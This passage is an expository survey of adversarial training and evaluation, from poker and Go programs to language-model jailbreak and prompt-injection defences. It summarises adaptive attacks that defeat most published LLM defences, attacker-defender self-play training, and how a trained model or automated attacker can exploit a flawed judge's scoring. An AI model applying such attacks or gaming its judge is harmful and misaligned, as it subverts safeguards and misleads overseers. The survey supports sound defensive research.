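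Deterrence is also hard to detect when attacks are common. If rangers find fewer snares this year, poachers may have given up, moved to the next valley or learned to hide snares better. If they find more, patrols may have improved or poaching may have increased. Repeatedly patrolling randomly chosen areas with the same effort each time would help separate these explanations, but it would take rangers away from places where they expect to find snares.

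The airport, the air marshals and the Coast Guard did not randomly assign sites or periods to the new and old schedules. Their evaluators had to compare results from before and after the change, or real schedules with modelled alternatives, while staffing, threats and other security measures were also changing. With a randomised comparison, they could have measured how predictable the schedules were to a trained observer, how many officers they required and how many weapons those officers found, but even a perfect comparison would have taken a very long time to detect a change in the number of terrorist attacks.

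## Experiments with trained agents in games and simulations

Two programs can play each other millions of times, while even a large study with human attackers yields only thousands of attacks. Developers can therefore train a defending agent against far more attacks than it would meet in use. They often use self-play, in which the agent plays against copies of itself. The trained agent's strategy is usually fixed, so any worst-case guarantee has to come from the training or from a check afterwards.

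### Why self-play can work

In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret on both sides is enough. Suppose two learners play $T$ rounds and each ends with an average external regret of at most $\varepsilon$. Write $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for their average strategies and $\bar u$ for the first player's average payoff. The first player's regret compares $\bar u$ with the best fixed action against the opponent's actual moves, which averaged $\bar y$, so

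$$\max_x u(x,\bar y)\;\le\;\bar u+\varepsilon .$$

The second player's average payoff is $-\bar u$, and the same reasoning gives

$$\min_y u(\bar x,y)\;\ge\;\bar u-\varepsilon .$$

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

$$\max_x u(x,\bar y)-\min_y u(\bar x,y)\;\le\;2\varepsilon .$$

The payoff $u(\bar x,\bar y)$ lies between the two terms on the left, so neither player can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by deviating from the average strategy. The game's value also lies between them, so each average strategy has exploitability at most $2\varepsilon$. The subtraction works only because the same $\bar u$ appears in both lines, which requires a zero-sum game.

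The proof covers the average strategies, not the latest ones. Suppose the guard with doors worth 3 and 1 repeatedly watches the front for three nights, then the back for one. His average strategy is optimal because it covers the front three quarters of the time. But if training stops on a back-door night and he keeps that night's strategy, the thief takes 3 from the front every night.

### Poker

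Poker has too many strategies for a learner to treat each one as an action. Even Leduc hold'em, the miniature game from the first section, has more than $10^{86}$ deterministic strategies. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), introduced in 2007, instead tracks regret at each decision point, where a player has only a few actions. Keeping these regrets low also keeps the regret of the whole strategy low.

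At each decision point, the player chooses among the actions with positive regret in proportion to that regret. With regrets of 6 for raising, 2 for calling and −4 for folding, the player raises three quarters of the time and otherwise calls. A faster variant, CFR+, resets negative regrets to zero. If folding's regret then rises by 1 and the other regrets stay the same, the player folds one time in nine. Under ordinary CFR, folding would have a regret of −3, so the player would still never fold. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that CFR+ also weights each iteration in the average by its number, so after 1,000 iterations the second half counts for three quarters of the average.

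Bowling, Burch and colleagues, in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, applied CFR+ to two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. The game has about $3\times10^{14}$ decision points. A cluster of 200 machines ran for 68.5 days and produced a strategy called Cepheus, with an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) per game. The target was 1 thousandth because, at that level, someone who played a perfect counter-strategy for 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of ending up behind.

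The $2\varepsilon$ bound does not certify Cepheus, because it covers the average strategies and the final program uses those from the last iteration, which turned out to be less exploitable. Bowling and colleagues instead based their guarantee on the program's measured exploitability, which they found by computing an exact best response through the whole game. The same calculation puts the game's value for the dealer between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths. These bounds are the two terms of the last inequality above. They differ by about twice the exploitability figure of 0.986, apparently because that figure averages over both seats.

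Playing strength is measured differently from exploitability. In an extended version of the paper, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) compared the exploitability of older programs with those programs' losses to Cepheus.

| Program | Loss to a best response | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |
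| Cepheus | 1 | 0 |

*(Thousandths of a big blind per game)*

Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than Polaris against Cepheus, but a best response would have won almost twice as much from Hyperborean as from Polaris. Cepheus plays the same strategy against every opponent, so it does not target particular weaknesses. The differences in results against Cepheus are also small compared with the effect of luck, which leaves a margin of error of about 31 thousandths of a big blind per game even after 100,000 ordinary games.

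Matches against people don't reliably test the worst case either. Polaris narrowly beat professionals in a 2008 match, although it would have lost 235 thousandths of a big blind per game to a best response. A professional typically hopes to win 50 from a weaker player. Results also depend on which people play. Among website visitors who played at least 500 games against Cepheus, the weakest fifth lost 225 thousandths per game and the strongest fifth lost 87, while the program's exploitability stayed the same.

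In no-limit poker, where players choose the size of their bets, exact best responses are infeasible to compute. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) used a fast approximate attack instead and found that leading programs were more exploitable than a player who folds every hand. Such a player loses 0.75 big blinds on average, while the programs that treated similar hands as identical lost more than 3.

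*DeepStack* (2017) gives a bound for a no-limit program that solves the game afresh at each turn and estimates the value of later positions. After $d$ such steps with $T$ iterations each, the exploitability is at most

$$\frac{(d+1)k}{\sqrt T}+(2d+1)\,j\,\varepsilon_E ,$$

where $\varepsilon_E$ bounds the estimation error and $k$ and $j$ are constants of the game. More computation shrinks the first term only. With three steps, the second term is seven times the error times $j$, so the guarantee is only as good as the estimates, and it is hard to see how anyone could check those in every position of so large a game.

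### From tables to neural networks

Minimax reasoning entered reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, well before these poker programs. In 1994 Michael Littman published minimax-Q, an algorithm for zero-sum Markov games. It keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a,o)$ for every state $s$, own action $a$ and opponent's action $o$, and values each state as if it were a small zero-sum game:

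$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\min_o\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(s,a,o).$$

After each move, the learner shifts $Q(s,a,o)$ towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the next state. If it tries every combination of state, action and opponent action often enough, the estimates converge to the minimax values. Go has around $10^{172}$ positions, too many to store these estimates in a table.

In 2017 Lerrel Pinto and colleagues trained two neural networks in turns, one to control a simulated robot and the other to push it off balance. The resulting controllers coped better with changes in mass and friction than controllers trained without an adversary, and they also did well without an adversary pushing the robot. But they had no minimax guarantee, because the second network could apply only limited forces and nothing ensured that it had found the most damaging ones.

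Self-play with neural networks has the same difficulty. The $2\varepsilon$ proof requires low regret against every alternative strategy, including strange ones, but a network mostly explores variations on what it already does. Developers also usually keep the network's latest version instead of an average over all of training. In 2020 Adam Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries that beat simulated humanoid robots which had learned by self-play. Those robots were not very capable, though, so much stronger agents might still have been safe.

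### Beating a superhuman Go program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested adversarial policies against KataGo, the strongest public Go program. KataGo learned by self-play and plays far better than the best humans. For each move, its neural network suggests continuations and the program searches through them. The number of search steps per move, called visits, can range from one to millions.

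The attackers could run a frozen copy of KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Their adversary started from random play and trained on games against the copy, learning only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. An untrained adversary would lose every game to full-strength KataGo and learn little, so it first faced early, weak versions, then stronger ones, then versions with more search.

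The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Two passes in a row end a game of Go, and under the computer scoring rules KataGo got no points for territory in which the adversary still had stray stones. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

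They repeated the attack against the patched program, and the new adversary found a quite different strategy. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it loses the ring, sometimes until one move before. The adversary won 97% of games against unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the best human level. At ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

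The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from its games and used it without computer help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. The adversary itself won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it was not trained against.

If both sides take black equally often, the value of the game is a 50% win rate by symmetry. A 97% win rate against KataGo therefore shows that its exploitability is at least 47 percentage points, out of a possible 50. This is consistent with the self-play theorem, because KataGo's training never achieved the low regret that the theorem requires. A copy of KataGo that had used the ring attack in self-play would have won 97% of its games instead of half, so KataGo's average regret was about 0.47 per game or more.

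### New defences, new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. The original adversary soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved program, and by May 2023 it was winning 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, again by using rings.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own ongoing training on ring positions. For the second, they trained KataGo and an adversary alternately for nine rounds, with 18% of KataGo's games in each round played against the latest adversary. For the third, they trained a new program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the older type caused the vulnerability. They then trained new adversaries against each finished program.

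| Program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computing, as share of program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
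| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(Wang and colleagues gave the first adversary's share as 14%. The later paper puts KataGo's training at about 21,700 days on one graphics processor, which lowers the share.)

Most of these adversaries used variants of the ring attack that changed the size of the ring or the stones inside it. A human beginner could learn to defend against all of these variants by capturing the small group inside the ring first. The 91% result against the December 2023 program came from a new attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating positions.

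Tests against known opponents can be misleading. The nine-round program lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries from its training, so testing it against those alone would have made it look almost unexploitable. A new adversary then won 91% of games against it, which puts its exploitability at 41 points at least, and a better attack might win more. The rounds of training had also made the program weaker at ordinary Go, and undefended KataGo beat it in 66% of games.

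Under the strict definition, a win rate below 50%, such as the 42% in the table, does not show exploitability, because a copy of the program would win half its games against the original. Such a win rate is still alarming because the adversary that achieves it can barely play Go. Tseng and colleagues therefore also ask how much computing an attacker needs and whether a program makes losing blunders that a competent human would avoid. All of their defended programs make such blunders.

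Some of the defences did make attacks harder. One adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The attack on the vision transformer rules out the older network type as the cause, but it used almost five times as much computing as the program itself, so it doesn't show that the new type can be beaten with little computing. Training against a long list of attacks also takes a lot of computing, because the defender has to find them first. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

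All these attacks also depend on an opponent that does not change. Tseng and colleagues suggest programs that update while an attacker is looking for weaknesses, in which case the regret guarantees from the earlier sections would apply again. Suppose an operator uses EXP3 to choose one of five Go programs for each game. Over 10,000 games, the operator's win rate would be at most about 7.5 percentage points below that of the best of the five against the same play. But if all five misjudge rings, even the best one will lose, and most of the superhuman programs tested so far have this weakness.

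Tseng and colleagues' experiments seem to be the latest full round of attack and defence in Go. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the KataGo attack as a leading example of such weaknesses and describes MADRID, a method that collects many different game situations in which an agent fails, without training an opponent. Searches of this kind, which need less compute, might ease the shortage of attacks to train on. Researchers have also applied attacker-and-defender training to language models, as in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025).

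Other training methods may do better than ordinary self-play. Tseng and colleagues point to methods that train against a population of strategies, and to DeepNash, which approximates an equilibrium in the board game Stratego. Both come closer to meeting the conditions of the $2\varepsilon$ proof, but they would still need to be tested against new adversaries.

### Defending simulated computer networks

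The Go experiments suggest that training against stronger attackers is worthwhile but never sufficient. In *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) found that it can also backfire. They simulated a ransomware attack on a network of 50 computers. Each computer has a vulnerability score, may be under the attacker's control, and may show an alert. Control and alerts alone give the network about $10^{30}$ possible states. The defender sees the alerts, some of them false, and can scan the network, patch computers or restore them to a clean state. The attacker wins by controlling more than 80% of the network.

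The attackers and defenders were both trained with a standard reinforcement learning method across 3,000 simulated attacks. An "optimistic" defender trained against an attacker that could see only the computers it controlled and their neighbours, while a "pessimistic" defender trained against an attacker that could see everything the defender saw. Galinkin and colleagues then ran 500 trials against each type of attacker, and against a scripted attacker that neither defender had trained against.

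The optimistic defender did better on average. Restoring a computer, the action with the largest penalty, made up 42% of the pessimistic defender's actions but only 33% of the optimistic one's. During training, the pessimistic defender had learned to keep its losses small and stopped finding ways to win. Training it for up to 10,000 rounds made it perform even worse. Both defenders did well against the scripted attacker, which suggests that training against learned attackers helps even a defender that will face a simpler one.

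It is tempting to read this as evidence against minimax planning, but two different effects can make a pessimistic defender do badly. The first is the cost of insurance, familiar from the maximin schedules. Suppose a defender has two possible policies, with these losses:

| Policy | Well-informed attacker | Poorly informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly restoring | 5 | 4 |
| Mostly patching | 8 | 1 |

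The pessimist restores and never loses more than 5, which is the better choice if more than half of attackers are well informed. The other effect is that learning can fail. A defender who almost never wins in training gets little information about what works, and might end up with a policy that loses 7 against either attacker. Her training for the worst case would then have failed to limit her loss to 5.

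Galinkin and colleagues' training curves look more like a failure of learning. Their pessimistic defender came from a training run that got stuck, so it was not a minimax strategy either. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem training their adversary against KataGo and solved it by starting with weak opponents, so gradually increasing the attacker's knowledge might have helped here too. The optimistic defender's advantage is also uncertain, because the fully informed attackers it faced in the trials had apparently not trained against it. The Go programs also looked safe until somebody trained an adversary against the finished version.

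*Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024) models a slow, stealthy intrusion into a network of 64 servers. The state is just the number of compromised servers. At each step, the attacker can try to compromise another server, and the defender can restore the system, but doing so interrupts service. The defender sees only alerts, while the attacker is assumed to see everything. Hammar and colleagues make this pessimistic assumption partly because nobody knows what a real attacker can see, and partly because it makes the game much easier to solve.

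Hammar and colleagues are mainly concerned with a defender whose model is wrong. In 2017, many organisations mistook the NotPetya malware for ransomware and responded as if it were, although its purpose was destruction. In Hammar and colleagues' method, the defender assigns probabilities to a set of possible models, which need not include the true one, and updates those probabilities as alerts come in. The defender then simulates a few steps ahead under its current beliefs, assumes a simple base strategy after that, and takes the action with the lowest expected loss.

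Hammar and colleagues prove that the beliefs converge to the best-fitting models in the set. The best fit can still be badly wrong, and more data can make the defender more confident in it. Suppose that intruders trigger an alert 25% of the time, but the defender considers only 10% and 50% possible. If she first thinks them equally likely and then sees 25 alerts in 100 steps, she will favour 10% by about 47 to 1. After 50 alerts in 200 steps, she will favour it by about 2,200 to 1.

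They also prove a bound on how much the simulated look-ahead improves on the base strategy when the model is only a conjecture. This guarantee is weaker than a minimax value because it compares the defender with its own base strategy. In simulations, the method settled on a strategy faster than current reinforcement learning techniques did. On a testbed of 64 virtual servers with ten types of intrusion, it blocked a larger share of attacks than Snort, a widely used intrusion prevention system, and a smaller share of legitimate traffic. However, the ten intrusion types were fixed in advance, so the result doesn't show how the defender would perform against an attacker that had trained against it.

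## Experiments on classifiers and language models under adaptive attack

An image classifier may label a photograph correctly and then get it wrong after someone alters the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. According to Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, the most reliable defence so far is adversarial training, which treats learning as a min-max problem:

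$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal L\big(h_\phi(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $h_\phi$ the classifier with adjustable parameters $\phi$, and $\mathcal L$ a loss that is large for wrong answers. The attacker picks the change $\delta$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that raises the loss most, and the developer picks the parameters that keep the resulting loss low. In the earlier sections' terms, the developer is the leader and the attacker is the follower.

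Nobody can solve the attacker's half of this problem exactly for a large neural network. Instead, the training program searches for a damaging change, typically for 1 to 50 steps, and trains the classifier on whatever it finds. The loss it minimises is therefore only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as in the Go experiments.

### Certified bounds and measured success rates

For a simple classifier, the worst case is easy to calculate. Suppose a classifier takes two pixel values and outputs "cat" if twice the first minus the second is positive. With pixel values of 0.6 and 0.5, the score is 0.7. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, the score falls by at most $3\epsilon$, so the output stays "cat" for any $\epsilon$ below 0.23. This is a certified bound, which means it covers every change in a defined set, including those that nobody has tried.

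Now let $\epsilon$ be 0.25. An attacker who lowers the first pixel by 0.25 and raises the second by 0.25 gets a score of −0.05 and changes the answer. Only about one in 400 permitted changes works, so an evaluator who tries 100 at random has a 78% chance of finding none. She would then report an attack success rate of zero for a classifier that an attacker can fool every time. Real images have thousands of pixel values, so random trials would almost never find the harmful combinations.

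In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues showed how to certify large networks by taking a vote over many noisy copies of each image. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a share $p$ of the copies gets the winning label, no change shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change the winner, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the certified distance is 0.64. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, such as rotating the image, even if a person would still recognise the picture.

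Most published defences had only a measured success rate, not a certificate, and many of those rates fell under later attacks. In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one leading conference and broke six completely and one partly, using attacks tailored to each design. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen more, although the designers of those defences had tried to test them against tailored attacks. Adversarial training remained more robust than most defences, at least against the kind of input change used in training.

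### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers working on language models forgot this lesson. They study two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, email or file so that a model working for somebody else follows them. Researchers usually tested defences against a fixed list of old attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs with small budgets.

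Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 12 defences of four kinds: added instructions in the prompt, further training on known attacks, separate filters, and checks that rely on something the attacker doesn't know. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

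The experiments gave attackers generous conditions because they were meant to test whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it took. Depending on the test, an attacker could see the model's internals, its output scores or only its replies. One automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, received the methods section of the paper describing the defence and had 32 sessions of five attempts each for every test case. Another used a language model to improve earlier attempts, could query the target up to 800 times and saw the filters' confidence scores.

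The table gives results for the second attacker on 80 prompt-injection scenarios, with two models behind the defences. The fixed attack is a standard template from the benchmark. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the system still completed.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
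|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (instructions) | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (instructions) | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| MELON (hidden second run) | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

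The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so it could not show whether any defence helped. Against Gemini, it made MELON and PIGuard look perfect. When the adaptive attack worked, it needed few attempts, with a median between 13 and 46 for Gemini.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the two defences based on instructions add no robustness. The Gemini results support this, but Spotlighting cut the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a large drop for a sample of 80 scenarios. That difference may not hold, because results varied considerably between runs of the search, and they expect that attacks with a bigger budget would overcome GPT-5 Mini too. PIGuard protected Gemini the most, but it also stopped the system from completing nearly half of the ordinary tasks it could otherwise do.

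Training on known attacks did no better. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported success rate of 2%, but the adaptive attack reached 96%. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed in every test case.

Data Sentinel is the most interesting failure here because its designers trained it with a minimax objective. It checks whether a text has distracted a model from a secret task. Its designers reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the reinforcement-learning attacker got past it in every case. The minimax objective protected Data Sentinel only against attacks that its training could find, and the attacker's better search found others.

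### A public contest

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each of its 40 challenges combined a task, a model and, in some cases, a defence. Participants could see the model's actions after each attempt, and they beat every challenge without being told which defence they faced, if any.

At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contest and the automated search covered, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. That comparison favours the participants, because hundreds of people could try each scenario and the search had one run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

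The contest also shows how much the choice of measure matters. In one MELON challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without the defence and 0.4% with it. At those rates, an attacker needs an average of nine attempts to succeed without the defence and 250 with it. The defence protects a system well if the operator can ban people after a few failures, but an attacker who can keep trying has about an 87% chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts.

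Such percentages are rough because they depend on who submitted what. For five of the six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard than without it. A filter that only blocks text shouldn't help an attacker, so it's more likely that different or more practised people attempted the defended version.

### When both sides adapt

All these attackers adapted to a fixed defence. In experiments on image classifiers, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues let both the attacker and the defender learn. Their attacker can only submit images and see the resulting labels. It starts from an image that already has the target label and moves step by step towards the image it is trying to disguise, using each returned label to choose its next query.

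In the work of Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, the attacker is the learner and the defender can corrupt his feedback, which reverses the roles of the earlier sections. They argue that a classifier that always answers truthfully will eventually give such an attacker what he needs, however well its developers trained it. Their defender therefore compares each query with earlier ones that looked like part of an attack, and returns the second most likely label if the query is similar enough. She doesn't know who sent the query, and she adjusts the similarity threshold by reinforcement learning.

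The experiments tested two existing attack methods, BAGS and HSJA, on a standard set of small colour images. An attack succeeded if it ended within a distance of 3 of the original image after at most 5,000 queries. The average starting distance was 20. Each figure comes from 100 attempts.

| Attacker | Defender | BAGS | HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | 5% | 100% |
| Learning | None | 100% | 100% |
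| Fixed | Fixed | 0% | 7% |
| Learning | Fixed | 93% | 85% |
| Fixed | Learning | 0% | 0% |
| Learning | Trained, then frozen | 30% | 2% |
| Trained, then frozen | Learning | 0% | 0% |
| Learning | Learning (best result for attacker) | 5% | 23% |
| Learning | Learning (best result for defender) | 0% | 1% |

Testing only the fixed version of BAGS would have made the undefended classifier look fairly safe. The fixed defence looked excellent until the attacker learned to get around it. The learning defence did much better, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed within about half a percentage point of the original, so honest users were hardly affected.

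The results in the last two rows have no convergence guarantee. When both sides learn at once, each faces a changing opponent, so the usual proofs for reinforcement learning don't apply. The outcome depended on the training settings, so Tsingenopoulos and colleagues report the best case for each side.

The defence's effectiveness also depended on which attacker it had trained against. After the defence's last round of training, the HSJA attacker succeeded 0% of the time, but OARS, another group's adaptive method built on the same attack, succeeded 50% of the time. Retraining against OARS reduced that rate to 5%. As with the Go programs, a low success rate for a familiar attacker was weak evidence of how well the defence would resist the next one.

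Adversarial training raised the average change that the two learning attackers needed, from 0.49 to 0.79 for BAGS and from 0.39 to 0.73 for HSJA. Both attackers still reached a 100% success rate because these averages are far below the limit of 3, so the success rate alone makes the training seem useless. With a limit of 0.6, the same training might have looked like a strong defence.

### Training an attacker and a defender together

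A developer can build this contest into a language model's training. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request to get past the defender, which then answers it. A second model scores the result, and both roles learn from the score.

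In the idealised game, the attacker picks a prompt $x$ from a strategy $A$, the defender draws a response $y$ from a strategy $D$, and the judge gives a score $r(x,y)$ between −1 and 1. The defender wants a high score and the attacker a low one:

$$\min_{A}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim A,\;y\sim D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

An unsafe response scores −1, a refusal scores 0 and a safe, useful response scores more than 0. Liu and colleagues prove that if the attacker's and defender's strategies form a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to every prompt is safe. If the defender gave an unsafe response to some prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time, so the equilibrium score would have to be −1. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything, which contradicts the assumption that it was playing a best response.

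The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt, but language models usually sample their responses. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAGIC* that the theorem then guarantees safety only in expectation. If a good answer scores 1 and a harmful one scores −1, a defender that gives good answers 60% of the time and harmful ones 40% averages 0.2, which is above zero.

Wen and colleagues use a stricter condition, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker would never send. A harmful response scores less than a refusal, so such a defender never gives one. This argument relies only on the defender's side of the equilibrium. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* similarly observes that, in its version of the game, the defender's best strategy can be worked out separately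 for each prompt and doesn't depend on the attacker. Its proof that the equilibrium is unique assumes that a strategy can set the probability of each response to each prompt independently, which a neural network can't do.

The developer needs an attacker to find prompts on which the defender still fails, because there are far too many possible prompts to train the defender on all of them. If the attacker overlooks a kind of prompt, nothing in the training ensures that the defender will respond to it safely.

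Neither theorem shows that training reaches an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues state. Their runs took two to four hours on four graphics processors and started from other developers' pretrained models. KataGo's self-play ran far longer, in a game with exact rules and an unambiguous winner, and still did not reveal the ring attack.

*DACE* (2026) describes two ways joint training of language models goes wrong. The attacker settles on a few attacks that score well, and the defender forgets how to resist earlier ones. *DACE* measures forgetting as the average rise in the success rate of old attacks, so if that rate goes from 10% to 25% during training, the forgetting is 15 percentage points. To counter both problems, the method rewards the attacker for variety and also trains the defender on a pool of old attacks. This brings training somewhat closer to the conditions of the self-play theorem,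 which concerns average strategies.

### How much the training helped

Liu and colleagues report improvements of up to 95%, but that figure comes from plain harmful requests, which the models already refused most of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate on one set of such requests fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On the hardest set of disguised requests, it fell from 68% to 21% for the same model and from 74% to 37% for Qwen2.5 14B. These are large gains, but they are far from the theorem's guarantee of a safe response to every prompt.

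Training against a changing attacker helped. With Qwen2.5 14B, a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks let through 51% of the hardest disguised requests, compared with 37% for Self-RedTeam. Attacks were also more varied in self-play, where no tactic accounted for more than 30% of them, while an attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic 86% of the time. After self-play, the Llama model complied with fewer harmless requests and scored about 13% lower on a test of following instructions, but the Qwen models did as well as before on that test or better.

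Liu and colleagues also tested the finished models against three automated attackers that were not used in training. One of them, X-Teaming, attacks over several turns of conversation, while the other two try to succeed with a single message.

| Model | X-Teaming, before / after | PAIR, before / after | AutoDAN, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88% / 62% | 30% / 15% | 52% / 45% |
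| Qwen2.5 7B | 88% / 80% | 31% / 19% | 56% / 34% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76% / 66% | 22% / 11% | 17% / 11% |

The defence carried over to all three attackers, which is good evidence that the models had not just memorised their training opponent. But X-Teaming still succeeded most of the time. One likely reason is that Self-RedTeam's training game has a single message and a single reply, so the theorem about its equilibrium does not cover longer conversations. All three attackers adjust to the model's replies, but none was built specifically to exploit Self-RedTeam. A tailored attack like those Nasr and colleagues used might succeed considerably more often.

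MAGIC uses separate models for the attacker and the defender, because Wen and colleagues think that a single model with opposite goals receives conflicting training signals. Each model is frozen while the other trains. They report better defence without loss of helpfulness. Except where they say otherwise, the same model judged safety in both training and evaluation, so those results can't rule out that the defender learned to produce responses which that model rates as safe even when they aren't.

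### A judge that makes mistakes

The rules of chess or Go determine who won, but whether a response is harmful is a matter of judgement, and in these games another language model acts as the judge. Both players therefore compete over the judge's score instead of actual harm. At equilibrium, the theorem guarantees only that the judge rates every response as acceptable.

Purely random errors by the judge do little damage. Suppose an unsafe response should score −1 and a safe one 1, and the judge gives the wrong score at random with probability $e$. The average score is $(1-2e)$ times the correct one. With $e=0.1$, every difference between average scores shrinks by a fifth but the order of the responses stays the same, so the players need more rounds to learn the same thing.

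Systematic errors change the game. Suppose the judge misses a share $m$ of some kind of harmful answer and scores each one it misses as a good answer. With a refusal worth 0, that kind of answer averages

$$-(1-m)+m \;=\; 2m-1,$$

so it beats a refusal once the judge misses more than half. A judge that is right 99% of the time overall may still miss nearly all harmful answers of one rare kind. Training will not reveal this, because the attacker gets no credit for harm that the judge doesn't notice. It does get credit when the judge wrongly condemns a harmless answer, so it may spend its effort on provoking false alarms. A real attacker wants the harm itself, and will look in the places that the training attacker had no reason to explore.

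The rewards that developers add to prevent needless refusals can make this worse. In Self-RedTeam, the judge also decides whether the prompt is harmful, and the defender loses points for refusing a harmless one. Suppose the defender gains or loses one point for whether its reply is harmless and another for whether it was right to refuse or answer, and the judge mistakes a disguised harmful request for a harmless one. A refusal then scores $1-1=0$. A harmful answer scores $-1+1=0$ if the judge catches it and $1+1=2$ if it does not. Harmful answers therefore score higher than refusals on average, even if the judge misses very few of them. A harmless reply that isn't a refusal would score 2 every time, if the defender can find one. MAGIC seems to avoid this problem by scoring refusals against the known label of the original request.

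Nasr and colleagues saw an automated attacker in their experiments exploit a scoring rule to raise its score in a way that gave no real evidence about the defence, so they checked all successful attacks by hand. Human judges also had to settle appeals in the contest because the automatic check sometimes failed.

Liu and colleagues offer some evidence that their gains are not just a product of the judge. Models trained with one judge also improved according to another, and separate judges scored the tests with the three outside attackers. The defender is therefore unlikely to have merely exploited one judge's quirks. These results are weaker evidence against mistakes that the judges share, which are quite possible because all the judges are language models. A sample of responses labelled by people, chosen to include kinds of harm that the judges rarely flag, would test for shared mistakes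 more directly.

### What a failed attack shows

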